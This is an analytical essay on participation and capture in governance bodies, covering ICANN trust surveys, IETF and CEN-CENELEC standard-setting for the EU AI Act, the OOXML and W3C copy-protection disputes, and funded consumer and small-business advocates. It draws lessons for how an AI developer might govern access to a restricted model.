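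Murphy (2020), in *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*, reported that Ethos called the refusal a "dangerous precedent" for the industry. Ethos had lost a large deal and could be expected to complain, but buyers do need to know in advance what ICANN will accept. The board partly addressed this concern by explaining at length why .org was a special case. It also left the registry free to apply again if a court in Pennsylvania approved its conversion.

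### How far people trust ICANN

The political scientists Hortense Jongen and Jan Aart Scholte tried to measure whether people believe ICANN is legitimate, not whether that belief is justified. Their 2021 paper, *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, draws on interviews with 529 people involved in internet governance, held between October 2018 and July 2019. They invited every board member, 182 staff members and a random sample of 741 people who took part in ICANN's policy work, along with 180 informed outsiders who worked on internet governance elsewhere. Each interviewee rated their confidence in ICANN from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high).

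| Group | Interviewed | Response rate | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 132 | 72.5% | 3.11 |
| Board | 30 | 100% | 3.00 |
| Participants in policy work | 305 | 41.2% | 2.45 |
| Informed outsiders | 62 | 34.4% | 2.18 |

Confidence in ICANN was highest among the people who run it and lower among those less involved. It differed surprisingly little between business, civil society, governments and engineers, or between men and women. Participants from sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and much of Asia had slightly more confidence than those from Europe and North America, although Europeans and North Americans dominate the meetings.

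A parallel survey asked 860 political and social leaders in six countries and in international organisations about ICANN and 13 other institutions. On a scale from 0 to 3, ICANN averaged 1.7, which put it fifth, just ahead of the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. But 49.7 percent of the leaders had no opinion or did not answer. The researchers left out the general public, because too few people know what ICANN is.

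Defenders can reasonably say that this is a good result for a body whose rules bind people in every country. Less influential groups at ICANN trusted it about as much as more influential ones did, and leaders who knew it trusted it about as much as they trusted some much older intergovernmental institutions. Critics can reply that the average participant's confidence was only between moderate and high, and that ICANN has no real standing with the billions of users who have never heard of it.

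The insiders' answers also call for caution because the survey may have missed the people ICANN had most disappointed, who are less likely to keep attending its meetings. South African leaders outside ICANN rated it at 1.29, well below the average for leaders, while participants from sub-Saharan Africa rated it above the average for participants. Jongen and Scholte suggest that ICANN's spending on outreach may have won over people from regions that used to be under-represented. Or perhaps only Africans who already thought well of ICANN took part.

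Trust among participants is also weak evidence that ICANN treats people equally. *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance* (Jongen and Scholte, 2022) found no relationship between how much inequality participants saw at ICANN and how legitimate they thought ICANN was. A participant may think that large companies have too much influence and still trust ICANN because it keeps the internet running.

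### What an AI developer could copy

A company such as Anthropic could copy much of the election's design for its access programme. It could let maintainers elect a few people to comment on its access rules, and verify voters by their control of a code repository, which would be quicker than posting a PIN. It could forward candidates' messages without revealing voters' addresses. It could also reserve seats for small projects, much as ICANN reserved one for each region, so that the best-organised group could not win every seat. Before the vote, it would have to say what the winners could decide. ICANN held its election without agreeing on this and abandoned the system two years later.

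ICANN's later experience is a good argument for having few layers. A maintainer should be able to send an objection straight to the people who will decide, and the company should publish the main objections with its answers. An elected panel could then press the company on objections it had answered badly, without controlling which ones reached it. If the panel or the company replaces an outside reviewer's findings about the panel with its own plan, it should have to explain each change publicly.

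A developer that wants to know whether people trust its programme should also survey those it refused and those who never applied. The firms that received Mythos Preview at launch would probably rate Project Glasswing highly, just as ICANN's staff rated ICANN highly.

Formal power is much harder to copy. ICANN could give users a vote on its board and a share in the power to dismiss the board because its bylaws could bind the directors. A panel of maintainers could only advise Anthropic unless the company accepted a binding limit, such as a rule that it may not change its criteria without the panel's consent. A company might reasonably refuse to let a panel force it to release a dangerous model, but it has less reason to object if the panel can only delay changes to the application rules or send rejected applications back for review.

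The .org case also depended on a public official who could make ICANN answer questions and did so on behalf of non-profits. California supervises ICANN because it is a non-profit, and that supervision does not cover Anthropic, which is a business. The Commerce Department showed in June that it could make Anthropic withdraw a model, but it was acting on national security grounds. A maintainer who objects to the access rules has no comparable official to turn to.

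## Open participation in technical standards bodies

At ICANN, a user's objection passes through several layers before it reaches anyone with power. Some technical standards bodies have far fewer layers because anyone can join the group that drafts the text. A *technical standard* is a shared specification, such as the one that lets any browser open an encrypted connection to any website. Companies can usually ignore a standard, but their products may then not work with everyone else's.

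Standards bodies follow two main designs. People take part as individuals in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which has written many of the internet's basic protocols since 1986. National delegations vote in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and in the European bodies CEN and CENELEC.

### Rough consensus at the IETF

The IETF has no members. Anyone can post a draft online for free, join a working group's public mailing list and criticise other people's drafts. Participants should speak for themselves, even if an employer pays for their time. Once a working group is satisfied with a draft, everyone else gets at least two weeks to object before a steering group decides whether to approve it.

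Chairs of IETF working groups settle disagreements by looking for "rough consensus" rather than by holding a vote. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, a 2014 guide by the engineer Pete Resnick, explains that a group has to consider every objection but may go ahead over one it has answered. In Resnick's account, a hundred people in favour and five against might not be rough consensus if nobody has dealt with the five people's argument. This protects a lone maintainer who has spotted a real flaw, and a company gains little by sending fifty employees to repeat a weak argument. It also gives the chairs a lot of power, since they decide which arguments the group has answered, though participants can appeal against their decisions. A committee with ten voting members, drawn by lot from experienced volunteers, fills most of the IETF's top posts, and no more than two of the ten can have the same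 employer.

Standards bodies that are open to anyone still don't attract a cross-section of internet users. Makers of network equipment, such as Cisco, Huawei and Ericsson, have long employed many of the people who write IETF standards. The IETF meets three times a year, usually on different continents. People can join online and ask for a fee waiver, but following one contested draft may still mean reading thousands of emails, and a volunteer might not have time to do that for many protocols.

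Money does little to help a group that joins a standards discussion late. In 2016 a group representing large American banks asked the IETF to keep an old key exchange method in TLS 1.3, a new version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Banks used the method to inspect traffic on their own networks. The working group had already decided to drop the method, because it let anyone who stole a server's key decrypt past traffic, and did not reverse that decision. The banks could easily have paid people to attend earlier, when the question was still open.

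### National votes at ISO and CEN-CENELEC

An engineer who wants to work on an ISO or CEN-CENELEC standard usually starts at a national standards body, such as Germany's DIN or France's AFNOR. The national body runs a *mirror committee*, which follows the international committee's work and settles the country's position. It also appoints experts to the working groups that write drafts. When a draft is ready, national bodies vote on it and send comments. At ISO each country has one vote, and a draft passes this stage if two-thirds of the countries taking an active part approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. CEN and CENELEC give larger countries' votes more weight. A final vote normally follows once the committee has dealt with the comments.

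| Stage | IETF | ISO and CEN-CENELEC | Who tends to drop out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | Anyone posts a draft | Usually a national body or committee proposes a project | People who hear of the work only once a draft exists |
| Drafting | Public mailing list and three meetings a year | Working groups of appointed experts | People without free time, travel money or a fee-paying employer |
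| Comment | At least two weeks, by email | About 12 weeks, mostly through national bodies | People who can't follow a technical draft or don't know it is out |
| Decision | Chairs and a steering group judge consensus | National bodies vote | People with no place in a mirror committee |

A company with offices in ten countries can join ten national mirror committees, while a small firm will probably join one at most. Universities sometimes pay for their staff to take part. In *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, White and Larsson (2025) told colleagues at Lund University that the university had supported membership of the Swedish committee on AI, so any employee could get involved. They still thought that academics took part far too little and that civil society groups struggled to take time from other work for standards.

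### Who writes the standards for the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. For example, it requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. EU product law has long worked this way. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that legislation sets "essential requirements" and leaves companies some freedom in how to meet them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks standards bodies to write *harmonised standards* that fill in the details. Once the Commission approves a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

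For AI, CEN and CENELEC gave this work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. More than 300 experts from 24 countries attended its plenary meeting in May 2025, and over 1,000 specialists were involved through mirror committees, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*. This is large for a standards committee, but a job applicant rejected by a hiring system has a stake in JTC 21's work and will almost certainly never hear of it.

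CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, compiled its own for *Bias baked in* (2025). The group searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee or whom others described as involved, and added a few from conference pages and similar sources. Of the 143 people it identified, 55 percent worked for companies (54 people) or consultancies (24). The group also collected figures for national committees that publish their membership, and cited an older study of ISO.

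| Committee | Business | Academia | Civil society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JTC 21, 143 people identified | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| French mirror committee | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| British mirror committee, 89 members | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Dutch mirror committee, 52 members | 30 people | Not given | Fewer than the branches of Philips |
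| ISO standards, 2004 study | About half, including consultants | Under 10% | 3% |

Business is probably the largest group, given consistent figures from several countries. Its exact share of JTC 21 is less certain. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, the count missed 57 of them, and the true share of companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39 to 68 percent. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that self-reporting favoured any sector, but consultants look for clients on LinkedIn and may be more likely than civil servants to advertise their committee work.

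The European Commission replied in February 2026, citing a questionnaire launched inside JTC 21 in March 2025. It found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This figure may differ from the campaigners' mostly because of how each count classified consultants. In the campaigners' sample, people employed directly by companies made up only 38 percent. If many consultants described themselves as independent in the questionnaire, both figures could be roughly right. The Commission gave no response rate or breakdown, and the full results are on a platform that outsiders can't access.

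A self-employed consultant may still work for a company with a stake in the result. JTC 21's rules don't require consultants to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent, and even the platform's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants also should not reveal who said what, or whom they work for, when they use information from outside the official minutes. This rule can help people speak frankly, but it prevents outsiders from noticing when several apparently separate experts have the same employer.

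One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that they all had "the same line manager". The report found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei in JTC 21. Microsoft employees also regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation's leader must present the position the national committee has agreed, but can influence how the committee reaches it. An officer in one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. So the membership figures may understate the advantage of firms that can pay someone to attend every meeting.

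### Representatives without a vote

EU Regulation 1025/2012 tries to correct this imbalance by requiring standards bodies to help certain groups take part and letting the Commission fund one European organisation for each group. Four organisations funded this way follow JTC 21. The Commission gave them these average yearly grants for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part.

| Organisation | Speaks for | Average yearly EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
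| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads a task group on inclusiveness |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |

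They can attend meetings, propose text and comment on drafts, and the Commission consults them before it requests a standard. They can't vote, because only national bodies do. A well-prepared expert can persuade a working group, but drafting doesn't always end in consensus, so the lack of a vote matters. SBS has more influence than an ordinary participant because it leads the group that wrote the first AI Act standard to be published. The leader of a working group can make sure that a small firm's objection is heard, even without a vote on the result.

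The grants pay for staff who can take part regularly, which volunteers can't. The Commission's own evaluation found that EU money covers most of the organisations' costs, though they still have trouble with long procedures and fragmented participation at national level. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that collecting feedback while taking part in meetings was a full-time job. An unnamed expert from another non-profit needed nine months just to get access to documents.

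Companies don't always win in JTC 21. ISO already had a standard for managing AI, ISO 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. According to one expert, large technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it. Others objected that it dealt with risks to an organisation, while the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 decided to write a separate standard, reusing ISO's text only where it fitted. The European Commission also judged 42001 unsuitable. The organisations without a vote may have contributed to this outcome, but the Commission had more power because it can refuse to give a standard legal effect. Non-profits at ICANN similarly did best when a public official with authority over the decision agreed with them.

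The dispute took over a year, and the delay later became a reason to limit discussion.

### How JTC 21 speeded up

The AI Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but standards were running late. Slides published by the Council of the EU mention the technical difficulty of the work, the time needed to include different views, and the large number of experts on the committee who were new to writing standards. Teaching them the procedure probably took time.

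In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) said the working groups would see these drafts for final comments before a public enquiry. If national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would skip the final vote and deal with any comments in the standard's next version. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the boards had also postponed new projects that the Commission hadn't requested.

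Organisations without a vote had less time to persuade others. Normally, a consumer group that found a serious gap during the enquiry could press the committee to fix it before publication. Under the new rules, companies might already be using the flawed version while the committee worked on the next. The small drafting group also favoured people who were already active, most of whom presumably had employers paying them to take part.

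CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that several committee members warned the measures could undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that the enquiry remained open to everyone. They had good reason to hurry, because without a standard companies would have to guess what the law required, which is easier for large companies that can pay lawyers to help.

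But the EU then extended the deadline to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those used in hiring (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The boards couldn't have counted on this in October 2025, but once they had another 16 months, they had much less reason to put off dealing with comments.

The first standard, EN 18286, covers how companies should manage the quality of their AI systems. National bodies and 17 partner organisations could comment on the draft during an enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. DIN (2026) sold the draft from €149.80, while the Greek standards body displayed CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) on its website. The price would hardly deter a company, but it might deter a volunteer who didn't know about the Greek site. CEN and CENELEC published the finished standard in July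 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC's experts with contributing from the start.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the standards bodies' experts, the consultants' clients and the meeting minutes, as it partly does for its own expert groups. The Commission answered that standards bodies are private, and that the expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules would exclude companies that make AI systems. This is a fair objection to copying those rules in full, but a company can disclose its interest and still take part.

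The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration in its decision of 25 November. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly and is working to involve civil society more, but encouraged it to press standards bodies to be more open and suggested how. The first standard already had legal effect by then, so more openness could help only with later ones.

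### The vote on Microsoft's document format

National voting is also vulnerable to people who join a national body only to win a particular vote. In 2007 Microsoft wanted ISO to approve Office Open XML (OOXML), the document format its Office programs use. Some governments wanted to use only formats covered by open standards, and ISO had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument, which IBM supported. A fast-track procedure gave national bodies about five months to vote on the OOXML draft, which was some 6,000 pages long.

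In Sweden, about twenty companies joined the national committee shortly before it voted. Most were Microsoft partners, and the committee voted in favour. Microsoft then admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support for joining and voting yes, and called the offer a mistake. The Swedish standards body annulled the result, officially because one participant had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained. About ten countries also upgraded to full voting membership at ISO before the ballot closed in September 2007, and most of them voted yes.

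OOXML still failed. Only 53 percent of full members voting for or against it approved, short of the required two-thirds. Among all members voting for or against, 26 percent opposed it, just over the limit. In February 2008 delegates met in Geneva for five days to deal with about a thousand proposed responses to national comments. Several countries then changed their votes, and OOXML passed with approval from 75 percent of full members and opposition from 14 percent of all members, again not counting abstentions. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success. Norway had voted yes even though most of its technical committee was opposed, and 13 of the committee's 23 members later resigned.

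Like Microsoft, IBM and free software campaigners lobbied national committees for support. Microsoft's defenders could also argue that millions of people already used the format, so it was better for an international body to control it than for Microsoft alone. But some of the countries that had upgraded to full membership later failed to return their ballots, so the ISO subcommittee for document formats had trouble getting enough votes for unrelated work.

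Requiring members to attend a few meetings before they can vote would have prevented much of this, because a company couldn't then fill a committee the week before a decision. For the same reason, a developer or foundation that polls maintainers could finalise the list of voters before it announces the question. The attendance rule would keep some sincere latecomers from voting, but they could still submit comments.

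### Copy protection and the World Wide Web Consortium

A non-profit can have a vote, skilled staff and a clear argument and still lose a dispute over a technical standard. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for web pages, and its members are mainly companies, universities and non-profits that pay a fee. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, joined in 2013 to oppose Encrypted Media Extensions, a standard that lets browsers play copy-protected video from services such as Netflix.

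EFF worried mainly about American law, which often forbids people to bypass copy protection even for a lawful purpose, such as looking for security flaws or making a film accessible to blind people. EFF eventually offered a compromise in which W3C could publish the standard if members promised not to use such laws against people who had done nothing else wrong. Many companies refused, and W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, approved the standard without the promise in July 2017. He argued that film companies would use copy protection whatever W3C did, and that users would have better privacy and security in a browser than in separate apps.

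EFF appealed, which no member had done before. W3C's members upheld the decision by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions, and EFF resigned in September. Its campaign had persuaded nearly a third of those who took part. But W3C gave each member one vote, whether it was a film company, a browser maker or a digital rights group, and most people who watch video online belong to no such organisation.

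At the IETF, the chairs would have asked whether anyone had answered EFF's argument about security researchers. Berners-Lee's case for putting copy protection in browsers doesn't really answer it, because W3C could have published the same standard with the promise not to sue those researchers attached, though it might then have lost the companies it needed. The major browsers already supported the technology before W3C approved it, so rejecting the standard would probably not have removed it from the web.

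### Those who implement a standard and those who live with it

For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies in the United States and Europe about their influence on international standards. They concluded that technical skill and money are often necessary but not enough. Companies also need early notice of proposals and an effective way to present their views. European companies tended to do better at ISO and its electrical counterpart, because each European country usually has one central standards body that keeps companies informed and presents their agreed position internationally. The United States has many competing standards bodies, so its companies more often heard of a proposal late or failed to present a common position. In accounting, where the United States had the more centralised system, American companies had the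 advantage.

This evidence is mostly about companies, but the banks that joined the TLS 1.3 discussions late fit it well. Maintainers are organised even more loosely than American manufacturers, so a foundation that told them early about a planned rule could help them a lot, even if it never spoke for them.

Engineers have a reasonable argument for giving companies the largest role. The people who have to build something know what is feasible, and a standard protects nobody if they refuse to adopt it. The IETF includes "running code" in its informal motto for this reason. The European Commission makes a similar case for JTC 21, adding that companies are the main users of the committee's standards.

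This argument works best for questions such as how to format a message. It is weaker when a standard sets how much risk a job applicant should bear, because the employer and the software company implement the standard while the applicant bears the risk. Karen Yeung and a colleague, Shaw, propose that the Commission itself take charge of specifications for digital products that cause serious political disagreement, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The Commission has this power under the AI Act but said in February 2026 that it had no plans to use it. Officials would be easier to hold to account than a private committee, though they would still need companies' technical advice and might hear mostly from the largest ones.

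If AI developers and their partners agreed on a standard for reporting flaws that AI has found, maintainers would have to read the reports and repair the code, so the case for giving implementers a say would apply to them as much as to the companies sending the reports. A working group could hold its discussions on a public mailing list, as the IETF does, and pay a few maintainers to follow it. Deciding who gets access to a restricted model is more like deciding how much risk is acceptable, because hospital patients and many others have a stake in the answer. Maintainers' technical knowledge would be useful there too, but technical knowledge wouldn't entitle them or the companies to decide for everyone else.

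## Who pays the representative of small firms and consumers

The European Union pays organisations to speak for small firms and consumers in standards bodies, because neither group raises enough money on its own. In the United States, large companies have often paid for this representation instead. Their money lets a representative hire staff and travel to meetings, but small firms and consumers may need the representative most when they disagree with its sponsor.

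### Influence without bribery

Suppose an association of small security firms gets $3 million of its $4 million budget from an AI developer, which decides each year whether to renew the grant. Even though the developer never asks for a favour, the association's director knows that most of her staff would lose their jobs without the grant. She may therefore tone down her criticism of the developer's access rules, or write about something else, without the members ever knowing.

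The developer can also influence what the association knows. If it supplies the only figures on how many small firms it refused, the association will have to rely on them. It can also send far more material than a small staff can read, which the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz calls "information capture" in *Preventing capture through consumer empowerment programs* (2013). Staff who hope to work for the developer one day also have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

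Sometimes the representative sincerely changes her mind. James Kwak, another legal scholar, studied regulators who came to see the world as the industry did, which he called *cultural capture*. Moss and Carpenter explain in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that such regulators believe advancing the industry's agenda is the best way to serve the public. A director who spends her weeks with a developer's engineers and rarely meets the owner of a small firm could come to believe the same, even if she never thinks about the grant.

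### Telling capture from honest agreement

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in 1971. He argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors, and that politicians supply this regulation in return for votes and money. On this view, a regulator can be expected to favour the industry it regulates.

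Moss and Carpenter think that regulators as fully captured as those Stigler described are rare, if they exist at all, and that firms now try to weaken regulation more often than they use it against rivals. They call capture *weak* if the regulation still does more good than harm, and *strong* if the public would be better off without it. Suppose a rule brings benefits of $100 million and costs $60 million. If industry pressure destroys $15 million of the benefits, the public is $25 million ahead, so capture is weak. If it destroys $50 million, the public loses $10 million, so capture is strong.

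A sponsored association can be weakly captured too. It may serve small firms less well than an independent one would, but still better than having no representative.

Almost every decision benefits somebody, so it is easy to see capture where there is none. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, which protected existing stations from competition. Scholars long treated this as a classic case of capture, but Moss and Carpenter report essentially no evidence of improper pressure from the stations. Listeners and manufacturers also supported the decision, because it kept costs down and quality up. Even regulators who are trying to serve the public may depend on companies for information about a complicated industry and reach decisions that those companies like.

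A sponsor's share of the budget therefore shows how much influence it could have, but not whether the sponsor has used that influence. Better evidence would come from an issue on which the sponsor and the members want different things, and from finding out whether the association changed its position after the money arrived or whether the sponsor wrote the position. Reiss (2012) similarly argues that a regulator's close relationship with industry can help or harm the public, and that only evidence can settle which.

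### Apple and the App Association

The App Association describes itself as the leading voice for thousands of app developers around the world. But the vast majority of its money came from Apple, according to *Apple flexes muscle as quiet power behind app developer group* (2022), a Bloomberg report reprinted in The Star. Apple is not a member, but four former employees of the association said the company played a dominant role behind the scenes in shaping its policy positions.

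The employees' account matters more than the funding, because it concerns how the association reached its positions. But they spoke anonymously, so readers can't judge whether any of them had a grudge. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, called the association a fake lobby for small developers, but Epic was fighting Apple in court over the App Store.

A small developer could sincerely agree with Apple on many subjects, such as app review, since customers may be more willing to buy an unknown company's app from a store that checks what it sells. Apple's commission on sales is a better test of whether an association funded by Apple is independent, because the commission comes out of developers' revenue. If the association fought hard for lower commissions while relying on Apple's money, that would be good evidence of its independence.

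### The Connected Commerce Council

Reporters learned more about the Connected Commerce Council (3C) because they could ask the firms it listed as members. Amazon and Google fund the group, and in 2022 it was lobbying against antitrust bills that would have restricted both companies. Its directory listed about 5,000 small businesses. Politico's *Group backed by tech giants claims thousands of members*, published in March 2022, reported that 61 of the 70 businesses its reporters contacted said they weren't members. By then, 3C had removed the directory from its website, saying it was updating the list.

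Rob Retzlaff, 3C's executive director, replied that every listed business had accepted terms at the bottom of an online form. Membership was free, and people often joined by signing up for business tools or events. One member, who owned a digital marketing company and wanted Congress to rein in Google, thought she had registered for a webinar. Unlike her, Olson's doctors knew they had joined the American Medical Association, even if they joined for its services.

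Other members knew who was paying. Alan Meyer, who owns a popcorn shop in Illinois, told Politico he was sorry that Amazon and Google funded the group, but said small businesses weren't going to pay for advocacy themselves. Retzlaff asked whether anyone in Congress would consult small businesses about antitrust bills if groups like his didn't exist. In effect, he was arguing that any capture of 3C is weak. But other groups were already organising small businesses, including the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which wanted tougher rules for Amazon. Its co-director worried that 3C was sending lawmakers so many messages that they would stop hearing from these other groups.

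3C also gave Congress research it had commissioned. In July 2020 its president, Jake Ward (2020), wrote to the House antitrust subcommittee that 30 percent of small businesses would have closed wholly or partly during the pandemic without digital tools. Even if this is correct, a shop that depends on Google's tools may still want Google to face more competition.

According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Plumbers, Pub-Keepers and Notaries*, at least six of 3C's key staff and consultants had worked for Google, Amazon or trade groups that those companies funded. 3C's critics have sponsors too. The Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit that called 3C little more than a front for technology platforms, refused to say who paid for its work. Fortune (2016) reported that Oracle, a rival of Google, had confirmed it was one of the funders of the campaign's project on Google.

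In 2025 Google emailed small business owners asking them to sign a 3C petition against a Californian privacy bill. The bill required browsers to let users automatically tell websites not to share their data. Google had taken no public position on the bill, and its name wasn't on the petition. The bill's author, Josh Lowenthal, learned of the emails only when reporters asked about them, according to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* (2025).

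3C said that owners were deeply concerned about the bill's effect on advertising. Two had spoken at its press conference, and one feared that customers who opted out of one kind of message would also miss her discounts. So some small firms did agree with Google. But the California director of Small Business Majority, which represents 85,000 firms, said that owners often signed such petitions without understanding the legislation.

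The bill passed the legislature after Lowenthal delayed its start until 2027 and added legal protection for browser companies, changes that helped Google. Lowenthal said his office had received no signatures or messages from small business owners. 3C's dependence on its sponsors is well documented, but there is little evidence of how it affected this law.

### A government office for small firms

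Governments can pay for a representative instead. In 1976 the US Congress created the Office of Advocacy within the Small Business Administration to speak for small firms inside the federal government. The president appoints its head, the chief counsel, and the Senate confirms the appointment, as Clark (2023), then the deputy chief counsel, told Congress.

The office monitors agencies' compliance with the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980. The Act requires an agency to analyse how a planned rule would affect small organisations, unless it certifies that the rule won't have a significant economic effect on a substantial number of them. Three agencies, which deal with the environment, workplace safety and consumer finance, must also hold a small-business review panel before proposing a rule with such an effect (Public Citizen, 2024).

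The panel consists of officials from the agency, the office and the White House's regulatory review staff. The office helps pick small firms to advise the panel, and the agency sends those firms information about its plans. The panel collects the firms' comments and normally reports within 60 days. The agency has to consider the report but can keep its plan. The firms benefit mainly from hearing about the rule early, while the agency can still change it easily. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require panels at many more agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *SBA Office of Advocacy*, but it never became law.

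The SBA Office of Advocacy (2025) complains that agencies avoid the whole procedure. In a reply to the GAO, Congress's audit agency, it said that agencies had wrongly classified about two-thirds of the most important rules as too minor to need a review. It put the cost to small businesses at over $100 billion. The estimate comes from an office whose job is to find such costs, though the GAO also thought that agencies' analyses needed improvement.

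Critics who favour stronger regulation distrust the office's research. The Center for Progressive Reform cited an earlier review in which the GAO examined ten of the office's research projects and found evidence in only one that the final report had taken peer reviewers' comments into account. The final version of the office's 2010 study of the total cost of regulation didn't address one reviewer's serious criticism of its method.

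The office is publicly funded, so it doesn't depend on sponsors like Google, but it still looks mainly for burdens on small firms. The owner of a small factory may want fewer safety rules, but its workers may want more.

### Consumer advocates in electricity regulation

The best statistical evidence on publicly funded representatives comes from electricity regulation. Since the early 1970s, 33 American states have created consumer advocates who take part when a utility asks to change its prices. A state commission decides how much profit the utility may earn and what it may charge each kind of customer. The advocate has no vote but can see the utility's evidence, call witnesses and appeal to the courts. In 2009 a typical advocate's office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1–2 million.

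In 2006, the Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison asked for a return of 11 percent on its shareholders' investment. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents the state's consumers, hired an expert who used a different method and argued for much less. The state commission allowed 10.045 percent, below the 10.19 percent its staff had recommended.

Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, studied 1,349 such reviews, covering 186 utilities from 1980 to 2007. A simple comparison could mislead in two ways. States with advocates might have favoured consumers anyway, and utilities might put off asking for higher prices where they expected an advocate to object. The researchers adjusted for lasting differences between states and estimated separately how likely a review was to happen at all. Their main results were:

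| Outcome | Estimated difference with an advocate |
| --- | --- |
| Chance of a review in a given year | 14 percentage points lower |
| Allowed return on shareholders' investment | 0.45 percentage points lower, against an average of 13.5 percent |
| Average utility's yearly operating income | $7.9 million lower, or 3.7 percent |
| Household's yearly bill, from the lower return | About $6 lower |
| Household's yearly bill, from the way prices are divided between customers | About $42 lower |

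The fall in income for one average utility was several times a typical advocate's yearly budget. But Fremeth and colleagues point out that most of the gain to households seems to have come from other customers, including businesses. Advocates usually have a mandate to represent all consumers, including small shops. However, governors and attorneys general appoint most advocates, and households have far more votes than shops. An advocate for "consumers" may therefore help one scattered group at the expense of another.

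The $42 estimate is also less certain than the others because it is based on only three states that introduced advocates between 1990 and 2007. As a further check, the researchers used the presence of a state ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, to predict whether a state had a consumer advocate. This method gave a larger estimated reduction in the allowed return, of 0.83 points. It is reliable only if ombudsmen have no other connection with electricity prices. States that favour ombudsmen might also choose commissioners who are tough on utilities, so the smaller estimate seems safer.

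### Three ways to fund a voice in insurance

Schwarcz studied similar programmes in insurance, where state regulators review companies' prices and policies. He distinguished government offices that act for consumers from programmes that support independent consumer groups. Carpenter and Moss (2013) report in *The Possibility of Preventing Capture* that he found considerable potential in several programmes and thought combining the two most successful forms could work especially well. The three arrangements below differ mainly in who controls the money.

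| Programme | Who speaks for consumers | Who pays | Who could weaken it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | A state office | Policyholders, through a small fee | The legislature, which decides how much of the fee the office gets |
| National meetings of regulators | People the regulators choose | The regulators, if the representative wants the money | The regulators |
| California | Groups that join a case | Insurance companies, if the group makes a "substantial contribution" | The insurance commissioner, who sets the payment rules |

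The Texas fee, 5.7 cents on certain policies, gave the state's Office of Public Insurance Counsel about $1.3 million a year for this work in 2024 and 2025, only 39 percent of what the fee raised. According to the office's *Agency Strategic Plan* (2024), its reviews of proposed prices in the previous two years saved consumers almost $23 for every dollar the legislature gave it. At its funding in those years, that comes to about $37 million. The office has reason to present its results favourably, and some insurers may have proposed higher prices than they expected to have approved. But even a tenth of the claimed saving would have covered the office's costs.

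The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings state regulators together, pays the expenses of consumer representatives who need help. Representatives may refuse the money to stay independent (ThinkAdvisor, 2015), but the regulators still choose them. In 2009 one representative, Birnbaum, complained that over a thousand people represented the industry at the association and a handful represented consumers. He put the entire consumer budget at $120,000, less than the salary of a single industry lobbyist (PropertyCasualty360, *Consumer Rep Complains He's Outgunned By Insurers*, 2009). Schwarcz had been one of the funded representatives, so he knew the programme well but had some stake in its reputation.

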